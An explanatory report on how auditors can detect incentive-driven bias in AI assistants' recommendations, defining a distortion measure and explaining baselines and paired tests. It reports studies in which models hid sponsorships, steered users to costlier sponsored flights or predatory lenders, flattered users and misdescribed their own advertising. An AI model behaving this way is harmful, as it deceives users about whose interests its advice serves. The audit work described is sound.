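# Detecting incentive-driven bias in AI assistants' advice from aggregate patterns

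## How AI assistants give advice and who gains from it

An AI assistant is a conversational system that uses a large language model to answer questions or give advice. Familiar examples are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, and many shops, banks and travel sites run their own assistants on models they rent. People ask these systems which phone to buy, which insurer to choose or whether to take out a loan. The company behind the assistant may earn more from one answer than from another, and that difference can influence the advice.

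A single reply will rarely reveal incentive-driven bias. Most shopping questions have several defensible answers, so an assistant could always name the option that pays best without writing a sentence anyone would object to. But an auditor can measure the bias by counting how often the assistant names that option over thousands of replies.

An AI assistant has a developer, which trains the model, and an operator, which deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a travel agency that rents a model is only an operator. An incentive here means anything that makes one answer more valuable than another to either company, or that earns it a higher reward in training. Examples include commissions, advertising income, sales of a company's own products, longer conversations and the user's approval.

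### From question to recommendation

An AI assistant learns to give advice in two rounds of training. In the first, the model learns to continue a passage plausibly from a very large body of text. In the second, human raters or another model score sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This score is called the training reward. If it rises when users click a thumbs-up or return the next day, replies that flatter users or prolong the conversation also become more likely, even though nobody wrote an instruction to do this or necessarily wanted it. An incentive introduced this way leaves very little trace, because its effect is in the model's numerical parameters and not in a document that outsiders could read.

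When a user types a question, the software places the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it, where users normally can't see them. An operator can use the system prompt to set a tone, forbid a topic, or mention which products earn a commission. Addison Wu and colleagues tested the last of these in a laboratory experiment reported by Portfolio.hu. They suggested to 23 models that the company would profit from a sponsored flight, which cost more than the alternative, but did not tell them to recommend it. Eighteen of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication on twelve models, came within four percentage points of one of the experiment's central estimates. Neither study tested a live service, but together they show that a system prompt can bias a model's advice toward the operator's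 interests.

Many assistants then run a web search or query a product feed (a file of sellers' items and prices), and the model writes its reply from a small selection of the results. The system that ranks this selection strongly influences the reply, and it could favour a partner or a house brand. Outsiders know little about this step. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above search results). They note that the companies do not fully document how search selects sources or how those sources contribute to an answer. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini displayed lists of websites that overlapped by only 5.4% on average. Licensing deals also affect what an assistant can draw on. OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to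 Reddit, and OpenAI has one with the publisher Axel Springer.

Outside sellers also try to influence this stage. The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* describes a French start-up that claims 100 clients for "generative engine optimisation", which means writing web pages so that chatbots will pick them up. When this works, the chatbot recommends the brand but its operator earns nothing from the recommendation. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, therefore distinguish this practice from paid advertising and from platforms favouring their own products, but warn that all three can look alike in the replies.

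The reply comes last and may appear with advertising. Placing an advertisement below an unaltered answer does not bias the answer, but it creates income that a biased answer could increase. Alex Yip of the analytics firm AppsFlyer says in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* that a paid placement may have little appeal once the model has established the best options and prices. By that reasoning, a slightly less conclusive answer would sell more advertising.

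### Advertising, commissions and the companies' promises

Microsoft has run advertising in Copilot since 2023, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, began testing it in 2024, according to The Straits Times. Google put advertisements into AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and had expanded them to eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. OpenAI came later but has moved faster. It announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

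OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records launches in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. A week later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to 31 European countries. Diario TI's *OpenAI lanzará ChatGPT Ads en 31 países europeos el 24 de agosto* (2026) gives the starting date as 24 August and adds that personalised advertising would be unavailable at first in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI added 26 more countries on 21 October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes OpenAI's total as 89, though it also gives 80, and reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI had said in September that its advertising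 income was running at $1 billion a year.

Advertisers pay per thousand displays or per click. Qiu and Mei describe a second-price auction, in which bids are weighted by relevance to the conversation and the runner-up's bid sets what the winner pays. By August OpenAI also let advertisers optimise for conversions, meaning purchases or sign-ups. In September it began to test agents sponsored by businesses, which users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls these Sponsored Agents.

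Commissions are harder to document. Qiu and Mei list checkout or shopping functions at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Meta, but a checkout function alone does not show who pays whom. These functions still matter to an auditor because a company that handles a sale is well placed to charge the seller a fee, and if the fee differs between sellers, the company earns more from some recommendations than from others.

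Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use, from 2025, which found that requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of conversations. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. If each of them held just one conversation, 2% would come to 24 million requests for recommendations a week, and a bias that shifted recommendations by 3 percentage points would change 720,000 of them. Requests for advice in the broad sense are more common. AdExchanger reports OpenAI research from mid-2025 that classed 8.5% of queries as "making decisions and solving problems", a category that includes many queries unrelated to anything for sale.

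The companies have published positions on all this. The table follows Qiu and Mei's survey of official documents as of May 2026.

| Service | Commercial feature | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Advertisements below replies | Labelled, visually separate, no influence on answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below replies | Separate from the reply; a short text explains the link to the conversation |
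| Google AI Overviews | Search and shopping advertisements | May appear above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
| Meta AI | Shopping mode | Conversations may inform advertising elsewhere on Meta's platforms; no disclosure of paid placement in chats |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No advertisements, no advertiser influence, no unsolicited product placements |

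The companies promise different things. In this summary, OpenAI and Anthropic directly address influence on answers, and Perplexity rules out payment for one kind of listing. The entries for Microsoft and Google concern where advertisements appear. The Straits Times reported in February that Google had repeatedly denied wanting to run advertisements in its Gemini chatbot.

OpenAI has since explained in more detail how ChatGPT selects advertisements. According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, a separate language model, the "orchestrator", summarises the conversation, retrieves candidate advertisements and weighs their value to the user before their value to the advertiser. It operates apart from answer generation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) says the orchestrator runs the auctions. At an industry event,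 Benji Shomair, OpenAI's head of monetization, repeated the promise that answers are "not influenced by the ads" (AdExchanger, *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*).

If the separation works as OpenAI describes, it blocks the most direct route to bias, in which an advertiser's bid affects the text of a reply. But the promise covers only advertising, so an assistant could comply with it and still favour its developer's own products or whatever its training happened to reward. Testing the promise would require comparing replies given with the money at stake to replies given without it, and neither the February announcement nor the August one reports such a comparison. In March 2026, OpenAI reported no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and low rates of users dismissing advertisements, but those figures would look the same if answers were biased and users could not tell.

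Independent work on the live ChatGPT service has so far mostly measured things other than whether advertising changes its answers. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, Emma Lurie and colleagues ran 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements. This finding doesn't show whether the answers above the advertisements changed.

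### Why the user cannot tell

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge a chair before paying and a restaurant meal after eating it. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality even afterwards. A driver whose car runs well again does not know whether it needed the new gearbox or only a cheap seal, and has to take the mechanic's word.

Advice is often a credence good, meaning that its quality is hard to judge even after someone has followed it. A person who opens the bank account an assistant recommended will learn what that account costs, but will probably never learn what an account the assistant left out would have cost. This is less of a problem for flights, whose prices anyone can look up in a minute, than for pension plans, whose value may not be clear for thirty years. Even then, savers see only the results of the plan they chose.

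The form of the reply also makes the advice harder to judge. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person in 79% of the replies that recommended a product, against 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews, so ChatGPT's advice often sounds like a knowledgeable friend's. Across the three services, whether the reply labelled some product "best" changed between repetitions for 27% to 40% of questions, so asking again is a weak check on the advice. In Wu and colleagues' laboratory tests, models that mentioned a sponsored option concealed the sponsorship 55% of the time on average, and the price 21% of the time.

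Users also cannot rely on an assistant to explain its own advertising accurately. When an AdExchanger reporter asked ChatGPT why no ads had appeared, it said ads ran only on mobile devices and included a chart with its explanation. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that this was untrue.

### A few statistical terms

Unlike a user, an auditor has many replies to compare. In an invented example, an assistant helps people choose a bank account, and its operator receives a fee whenever a customer joins Northgate Bank. An auditor sends the assistant the same question 400 times, and 140 of the replies recommend Northgate. Northgate's recommendation share, the fraction of replies that recommend it across a defined set of requests, is 140/400, or 35%.

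That figure alone doesn't show bias, since Northgate may simply be a good bank. The auditor also needs a baseline, which is what the assistant would recommend if there were no fee. Suppose the operator supplies a copy of the assistant that differs only in having no fee, and Northgate appears in 120 of its 400 replies, or 30%. The gap is 5 percentage points, and it is called a distortion if the fee caused it.

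Chance could also have produced it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so identical questions get different answers. If the true share of replies recommending Northgate is 30%, a batch of 20 replies will contain six recommendations of it on average, but about 11% of batches will contain nine or more through random variation alone.

A confidence interval expresses how far chance may have moved a result. It is a range calculated so that, if the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For a share p in n independent replies, the usual approximation is

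p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.35 and n = 400 this gives 35% plus or minus 4.7 points, or roughly 30% to 40%. The baseline is uncertain too, and the two uncertainties combine:

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/400 + 0.30 × 0.70/400) ≈ 0.065

The gap is therefore 5 points plus or minus 6.5, or between −1.5 and 11.5 points. That range includes zero, so the auditor cannot yet exclude chance. If the same shares had come from 4,000 replies on each side, the range would be about 3 to 7 points, and chance alone would be a poor explanation.

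Most auditors will not get a fee-free copy. They might instead compare Northgate with banks that pay no fee, but Northgate's size complicates that comparison. Because Northgate is large, it can afford fees, and hundreds of web pages discuss its accounts, so it turns up often in web searches. Size is then a confounder, a factor that affects both the incentive and the recommendation and so can look like a distortion. More replies would not help, because even four million would give a very narrow interval around the gap without showing whether the fee caused it.

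## What counts as distortion, and compared with what

The comparison of Northgate's recommendation share with and without the fee is one instance of a general definition. For requests of type x and an option j, the distortion is

D(x, j) = P(recommend j given x, incentive present) − P(recommend j given x, incentive absent)

In the bank example, x is the question about choosing an account, j is Northgate and the incentive is the fee. If the two probabilities are 0.35 and 0.30, D is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. D would be negative for a rival's account if the operator sold its own account and gained when the rival's dropped out of the replies.

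### The terms of the definition

P is the probability that a reply recommends the option, meaning the share of replies that would recommend it if the auditor kept asking forever. The 140 recommendations in 400 replies only estimate P.

The request type x covers whatever might properly change the advice, such as what the user wants, what the assistant knows about the user and which options are available. If an auditor defines x too broadly, the average may not describe any group of users. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the flight-booking experiment mentioned earlier, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 74% of the time to users of high socio-economic status and 27% of the time to users of low status. Pooling equal numbers of each gives about 50%, which is wrong for both groups. Both figures also come from replies given with the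 incentive present. A model might recommend more expensive flights to wealthy users anyway, so the figures alone don't show how much the sponsorship added.

The auditor should decide how to count recommendations before looking at any replies. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), five cat-food brands appeared in every list of recommendations, but their typical ranks differed. An auditor who counted any mention would find a D of zero for all five, even if an incentive had moved one to the top. A rule that counts only text may also miss distortion. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, describe two chatbots that give the same sound advice to see a clinician, but only one puts a booking with an affiliated clinic one click away.

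"Given" has a stronger meaning here than in ordinary statistics: someone switches the incentive on or off and leaves everything else unchanged, including the price and quality of every option. For online marketplaces, Haupt's *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* distinguishes between comparing a platform's own items with similar items from other sellers and asking how the platform would treat the same item if someone else owned it. D corresponds to the second comparison, so it leaves out some real effects of money. If Northgate raises its charges to pay for the fee, customers lose, but D does not include that loss.

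If each reply recommends exactly one option, with "no recommendation" counted as an option, the probabilities sum to 1 with or without the fee. The values of D across all options must then sum to zero, so Northgate's 5-point gain means the other options lost a net 5 points. It matters to users whether those points came from a nearly identical bank or from one with much lower charges.

### A property of many replies, and not of anyone's intentions

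D does not apply to a single reply. About 30 in every 100 users would hear the name Northgate without the fee, and about 35 do with it. Nothing in the text of the replies shows which of those 35 would otherwise have heard something else.

D does not measure intent either. A D of 5 points could come from an operator who wrote "favour Northgate" in the system prompt, or equally from a ranking program that somebody tuned to maximise income and never checked for its effect on advice. Wójcik and colleagues write that "affiliation is not intent", and warn that an outside audit of replies at one point in time cannot by itself establish the mechanism behind a pattern. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines manipulative conversational tactics by their effect on users, whether or not a developer planned them.

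Intent can also exist without distortion. In the flight experiment, the operator clearly wanted the sponsored flight recommended, but Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended it to high-status users when the model reasoned at length before answering.

Factual error is also different from distortion. An assistant can misstate an interest rate for reasons unrelated to money, and it can distort advice without saying anything false. Wu and colleagues found that models rarely lied about a flight's features, yet Grok 4.1 described the sponsored option in disproportionately favourable language 96% of the time.

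Random variation between runs has no consistent direction, so it averages out over many replies. Other tendencies do have a consistent direction, such as a preference for well-known brands. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that these brands received every recommendation when the products looked identical, but that this dominance disappeared once the products differed in quality. Such a preference can come from training text. It is present with and without the fee, so it cancels out in D.

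Outside sellers can also bias advice by rewriting what the model reads. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) formally defines this bias as a change in the model's choice when someone adds text to an option, such as a celebrity endorsement, that doesn't change the option's usefulness to the user. To measure D, an auditor instead keeps the text fixed and varies what the operator or developer stands to gain.

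### Four baselines

D includes the probability with the incentive absent, which an auditor can rarely observe. Four common substitutes for it can give different results. The table gives invented results for Northgate, which appears in 35% of the assistant's actual replies.

| Baseline | Finding | Apparent effect of the fee |
|---|---|---|
| The same assistant without the fee | Recommends Northgate in 30% of replies | 5 points |
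| A panel of independent advisers | Recommends Northgate in 25% of cases | 10 points |
| A score for charges, interest and service | Puts Northgate first in 33% of cases | 2 points |
| Customers' satisfaction a year later | Northgate's customers are as satisfied as other banks' | None |

Only the fee-free assistant matches the definition, but it can be hard to remove the incentive without changing anything else. *TourMart* (2026) proposes an audit for travel assistants in which a simulated traveller considers the same holiday bundles twice, once after reading a message from an assistant that has been told it is selling for a margin, and once after reading a bare list of specifications. The audit measures steering as the difference in how often the traveller accepts. But the list removes the sales language as well as the margin, so an assistant that wrote warmly about every bundle, regardless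 of margin, could still register as steering.

Deleting a sentence from the system prompt has the opposite weakness. It removes one route by which the fee could act but leaves any influence on search results or training in place, so the edited version may still be biased. If the incentive shaped the model's training, the proper comparison is a model trained without it, which probably nobody has built. A D of zero means that the fee did not change the advice, but the advice could still be bad, because an assistant without the fee may also be a poor adviser.

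Expert judgement is attractive because outsiders can obtain it without the operator's help, but experts often accept several answers. *RxEval* (2026), a test of how well models choose medicines, gives the example of metoprolol and carvedilol, either of which a doctor might prescribe for heart failure. Marking a model wrong for naming the other drug would be unfair, so the test offers a fixed list in which the alternatives to the correct medicines are wrong for that patient. This is a sensible way to test competence, but it would be a bad way to look for distortion because it removes the choice between acceptable drugs, which is where a manufacturer's money could most easily influence the advice.

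Asking a panel of experts how often they would choose each drug does not solve the problem. Suppose the experts split evenly and the assistant recommends carvedilol 80% of the time. It might have done so without any financial incentive, because a model trained on different text from what the experts read would not necessarily reproduce their preferences.

Measured quality and price give an auditor a more concrete baseline, but good advice can look like favouritism if the auditor fails to measure something that matters. This happens if Northgate has a branch in every small town and the score ignores branches. Haupt points to a less obvious problem with measured features that partly reveal who owns a product. On a marketplace, "shipped by the platform" may be a real advantage to buyers, but it also identifies the platform's own goods almost perfectly. An auditor who adjusts for it may therefore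 hide the favouritism while accounting for the advantage.

A merit score also depends on a record of what the user wants, and the assistant may have influenced that record. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that asks about the features on which a sponsored product excels. A bank assistant could ask whether the user values local branches, where Northgate is strong, and never mention overdraft charges, where it is weak. The user answers truthfully, and the final recommendation follows from the answer. A score calculated from the same conversation would support that recommendation and miss the bias introduced by not asking about overdraft charges.

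Satisfaction is the weakest of the four baselines. Users seldom learn how the rejected options would have turned out, and some distortions make them happier, so an auditor who relied on satisfaction would score flattery as good advice. Wójcik and colleagues summarise research by Cheng and others in which eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A single flattering exchange left users more convinced that they were right, and they trusted and preferred the systems that affirmed them most. In a study of 34 people, Shi and colleagues found that participants often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness.

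Sales figures are no better as a substitute. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) notes that a recommendation designed to win purchases may increase orders while misleading the buyer.

An auditor who can obtain the fee-free assistant should therefore use it as the baseline, after checking what else changed when the fee was removed. Otherwise, the auditor can turn to the other baselines, preferably in combination, because an expert panel and a price score tend to be wrong for different reasons.

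### Hard cases

Some cases look like distortion but harm nobody, and it helps to keep the two ideas apart. If u(j) is what option j is worth to a user who takes it, and users follow the advice, the average effect of the incentive on users is

change in value = sum over all options j of D(x, j) × u(j)

Suppose three bank accounts are equally good and an assistant recommends each a third of the time. One bank starts paying a fee, and the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. D, the change in share, is about +16.7 percentage points for the paying bank and −8.3 for each of the others. Because the accounts are equally good and the values of D sum to zero, users lose no value. The recommendations are still distorted, and each of the other two banks has lost a quarter of its recommendations to the paying bank.

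The sponsored option may be the best one. If Northgate's account is worth £20 a year more than the alternative, and the fee raises its share from 60% to 80%, users gain £4 a year on average. The definition still counts this as a distortion of 20 points, even though the advice has improved. It is worth counting because the fee does not depend on Northgate staying the best. If a rival cuts its charges enough to become the better option, the same distortion will cost users money. It also departs from Haupt's proposed rule for AI agents that a link to the provider may affect a proposal only through the predicted benefit to the user.

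If an assistant already recommends the best account every time, a fee from the bank offering it cannot raise that account's share of recommendations, and D will be zero however responsive the assistant is to money. An audit therefore needs requests where the paying option is plainly not the best as well as requests where it is. Wu and colleagues made the sponsored flight nearly twice as expensive as the alternative but otherwise equal, so any shift towards it cost the traveller money. With invented fares of £200 and £380, a D of 50 points would cost travellers an extra £90 on average.

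Flattery fits the definition even though nobody pays for it. Here the option j is an answer, such as "your business plan is sound", and the incentive is a training reward that rises with users' approval. The proper baseline is a model trained without that reward. The 49% figure above isn't an estimate of D because its baseline is people, who have their own reasons to be agreeable or blunt. Comparing versions of the same model trained in different ways comes closer. Wójcik and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points and made them more likely to endorse users' mistaken beliefs. This is the right kind of comparison, although training a model to be warm is not the same as rewarding it for approval.

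The hardest case is a model that favours its developer's products without being told to. Wójcik and colleagues report a study by Dubash and Friedler in which models ranked AI products from their own makers about 0.2 positions higher than independent performance tests justified. The developer gains from this, so an incentive exists, but it may not have caused the higher ranking. The relevant comparison is with a world in which another company owns the product and everything else stays the same, including what the web says about it. If the model would favour the product just as much in that world, the preference is a by-product of its training text, and D is zero. If the developer chose training examples or rewards with its own sales in mind, D is positive, even though no instruction mentioned the product.

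Research on self-preference shows how difficult it is to separate these possibilities. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written themselves to ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The preference was stronger in larger models, perhaps because they respond more to a style like their own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), which reports 72 experiments, raises the possibility that models in earlier work rated their own writing highly simply because it was familiar. Favouring a familiar style is different from responding to a commercial incentive, so an auditor who finds an unexplained advantage for the developer's product should report it as unexplained until evidence links it to ownership.

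### Why a single reply is not enough

The case for aggregate evidence depends partly on the empirical premise that an incentive can change how often an assistant names an option while every reply remains one that a reasonable adviser might have given. D is by definition a difference between two probabilities, and a single reply could have been drawn under either. If the premise holds, reading one reply cannot reveal the distortion, so an auditor who works from replies needs many of them.

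The arithmetic shows how little one reply is worth. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that Northgate's true share is 30%, its known level without the fee, or 35%. One reply that recommends Northgate is 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17, times as probable if the share is 35%. That moves the auditor's confidence in 35% from 50% to 54%. After 400 replies, of which 140 recommend Northgate, the ratio is

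(0.35/0.30)^140 × (0.65/0.70)^260 ≈ 10

and the odds favour 35% by ten to one. With 4,000 replies in the same proportions they would exceed ten billion to one. These odds are better than the earlier comparison of two batches of 400 would suggest, because here the auditor knows the 30% exactly and does not have to estimate it.

One objection is that counting replies is unnecessary when a system prompt has been leaked or disclosed, because the prompt can show an incentive in plain words. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and judged that roughly 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users. That category is much broader than commercial bias and includes, for example, instructions to hide that the assistant is an AI. Still, an auditor who finds "recommend Northgate first" in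 a prompt has learned something that thousands of replies might only suggest.

However, the prompt is not enough to determine D. In the flight experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast made sponsored recommendations 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus made them 28% of the time, given the same sort of encouragement. Reading the prompt alone would not have let anyone predict either number. A prompt that doesn't mention money is even weaker evidence, because the incentive may have acted through training or the ranking of search results. Prompts are most useful for identifying which options an auditor should count.

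The other objection, that some replies are indefensible by themselves, is correct and limits the first premise. Wu and colleagues gave models a sponsor whose service would probably harm the user, such as a predatory lender, and GPT-5.1 recommended the service 71% of the time. One such reply is enough to show that a user received bad advice, and a regulator need not wait for more. But the model might have recommended the same lender anyway, so finding the cause requires comparing replies with and without the sponsorship. Measuring the 71% rate also required many replies.

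Hiding a payment is wrong however good the product is, but a user can't detect it from the reply, because a reply that conceals a commission reads the same as an honest reply from an assistant that earns none. In a test with sponsored airlines, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. The researchers knew which airlines were sponsors because they had chosen them.

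## Switching an incentive on and off

In a paired test, an auditor gives an assistant each of many requests twice, once with an incentive present and once without. Northgate's size makes it hard to compare with banks that pay no fee, but its size is the same in both halves of a pair, so it cannot explain a difference between the two answers.

The method comes from audits of people. Civil-rights groups have long sent landlords and employers pairs of applicants who match in income and experience but not in race, and researchers have sent financial advisers actors with scripted details about their savings. Those audits are slow, and no two actors behave exactly alike. But an AI assistant with its memory feature turned off can answer the same question hundreds of times with no record of earlier conversations.

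### Building the pairs

To test the bank assistant, an auditor would take these steps:

1. Write the requests, for example 400 messages from customers with different incomes and habits, and fix the list of accounts with their charges and terms.
2. Prepare two versions of the assistant that differ only in whether Northgate pays a fee.
3. Send every request to both versions in new conversations, with the same model and settings and in random order, so that any change to the service during the test affects both.
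4. Have someone who cannot see which version wrote a reply record whether it recommends Northgate.
5. Count the pairs in which only the reply with the fee recommends Northgate, and the pairs in which only the reply without the fee does.

To create the fee-free version, it is safer to leave the fee out than to add an instruction to disregard it, such as "act only in the customer's interest". Wu and colleagues tried such instructions in their flight-booking experiment. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer, well above their usual rates. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended it much less often whichever side the prompt told it to serve. An auditor who used the customer-first prompt as a baseline could have concluded that sponsorship made GPT-5.1 less likely to recommend the sponsor.

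Leaving out a sentence also shortens the prompt, which can change a reply for reasons unrelated to money. To check for this, the auditor can keep the sentence but name a rival bank in it. If Northgate's share is higher when the sentence names Northgate than when it names the rival, prompt length cannot be the reason. But this comparison will tend to exaggerate the distortion, because a fee from the rival would take recommendations away from Northgate.

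### Counting the pairs that change

Suppose the 400 requests give the following results.

| | Recommends Northgate without the fee | Does not recommend it without the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Northgate with the fee | 110 | 30 |
| Does not recommend it with the fee | 10 | 250 |

Northgate appears in 140 replies with the fee and 120 without it, so the estimated distortion is (30 − 10)/400, or 5 percentage points. Chance is a poor explanation for this gap, though it could have explained the gap in the earlier comparison of two separate batches, which had the same totals.

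The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such counts in 1947. It uses only the 40 pairs that changed. If the fee has no effect, each of those pairs was as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the pairs did. If b pairs change towards the paying option and c pairs change away from it, the exact version of the test gives

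p = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin)

For 40 tosses that split 30 to 10, p is about 0.002.

Pairing helps because customers differ. In the example, Northgate suits 110 customers well enough that the assistant recommends it with or without the fee, and the assistant recommends something else both times to another 250. With two separate batches, one might contain more customers whom Northgate suits, and the margin of error has to allow for that. Pairing puts the same customers on both sides, which shrinks the margin from 6.5 points to about 3.1. An auditor who sends the same question 400 times gains nothing from pairing the replies, because there are no differences between customers to remove.

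### A worked example with simulated travellers

*TourMart*, the travel audit introduced earlier, applies McNemar's test to real output from language models, although its market and customers are simulated. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, is instructed to maximise commission and writes messages to sell holiday bundles. Another model plays the traveller. It reads either the sales message or a bare list of specifications for the same bundle, then rates how well the bundle fits, how far it trusts the message, and how risky and urgent the purchase seems. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the price and the traveller's budget to determine whether the traveller accepts or refuses.

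In an extended sample of 270 pairs, with Llama-3.1-8B as the traveller, eight pairs changed to acceptance when the sales message replaced the list. None changed the other way. The effect is 8/270, or 2.96 percentage points, and the p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)^8 = 1/128 ≈ 0.008

The factor of 2 is there because eight changes in the opposite direction would have been equally surprising.

This calculation excludes the other 262 pairs, in which the traveller either accepted both times or refused both times. Swapping the labels "sales message" and "list" on such a pair would not change the result, so the pair provides no evidence for either direction. The size of the effect does depend on the unchanged pairs. Eight changes in 20 pairs would give the same p-value of 0.008 but an effect of 40 points.

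The test depends on the changed pairs, so a large sample can still contain very little evidence. An earlier run with the same simulated traveller had 143 pairs, of which five changed towards acceptance and none away. If each change were equally likely to go either way, five changes in the same direction would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. At least six changes are needed to meet it. The larger sample came after this near miss, and extending a test until it succeeds makes a false alarm more likely, so the larger sample's p-value of 0.008 is somewhat weaker evidence than the same value from a single planned run.

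The main result comes from a different simulated traveller, Qwen2.5-14B. Across 143 pairs, its answer changed towards acceptance twelve times and away from it once, an effect of (12 − 1)/143, or 7.69 percentage points (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.003). The test assumes independent pairs, and these came from only 88 scenarios, but a second test that kept each scenario's pairs together also showed an effect.

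The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The audit used only borderline cases, in which a message could plausibly change the decision. The formula also limits a message's influence to 5% of the traveller's budget and gives each rating a weight chosen in advance. Tripling the weights and doubling the limit raises the effect to 10.49 points. Applying a stricter matching rule to the same data gives 409 pairs and different effect sizes.

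The comparison itself is also flawed, because the bare list states the commission rate and the traveller may be reacting to that disclosure as well as to the absence of sales language. *TourMart* proposes that a company could report its main result to an audit committee as 7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired sessions. This would mislead the committee, because the sessions were all borderline, the assistant recommended the same bundle in both halves of each pair, and only the traveller's acceptance changed.

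### Sponsored flights

Wu and colleagues tested which flight a model would recommend, using three or four models from each of seven families, including Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Grok-4.1 Fast, Llama-4 Maverick and Qwen-3 Next 80B. They gave the model a traveller's request for help with a journey from New York to Mumbai, along with one flight from a partner airline and a much cheaper one from an airline with no partnership. They chose the partner airlines at random in each trial so that an airline's reputation would not affect the average. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of traveller, and conveyed the traveller's wealth through details such as occupation.

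On average, the 23 models recommended the sponsored option to wealthier travellers 64.1% of the time and to poorer travellers 48.6% of the time, each with a margin of error of 6 to 7 points. The gap was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus, and three weaker models recommended the sponsored option slightly more often to poorer travellers. When models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by an average of 17.5 points for wealthier travellers and fell by 9 for poorer ones, though the fall is compatible with no change. These averages are safer to rely on than the earlier figures for Gemini 3 Pro, because Wu and colleagues report its rate for poorer travellers as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

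All of these trials had a sponsor, so the rates don't show how much the sponsorship added. Wording does have a baseline, because the partners were chosen at random. If sponsorship had no effect on wording, a model should describe the sponsored flight more favourably than its rival at most half the time, so the 96% rate given earlier for Grok 4.1 points to an effect.

*Just Ask for a Table*, the replication on twelve models, comes closer to switching the incentive off. Its ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials. When the traveller also told the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors, the rate fell to 3.7%. This drop of 43 percentage points is a rough estimate of the distortion, though a model told to ignore a sponsor may not behave exactly like one that has no sponsor.

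The request that gives the paper its title reduced the rate further, to 1.0%. In 465 of the 1,000 pairs, the model recommended the sponsored flight only without the request, and in six pairs only with it. By McNemar's test, a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance. But the request asked the model to draw up a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable flight, so the table alone may not explain the reduction.

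The replication supports the original's main claims better than its exact numbers. All ten open-weight models gave wealthier travellers more sponsored recommendations, but the difference was statistically clear in only three. Rates of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini-instruct to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. Only gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o appear in both studies, and the replication ran 100 trials per experiment on each, compared with 400 in the original.

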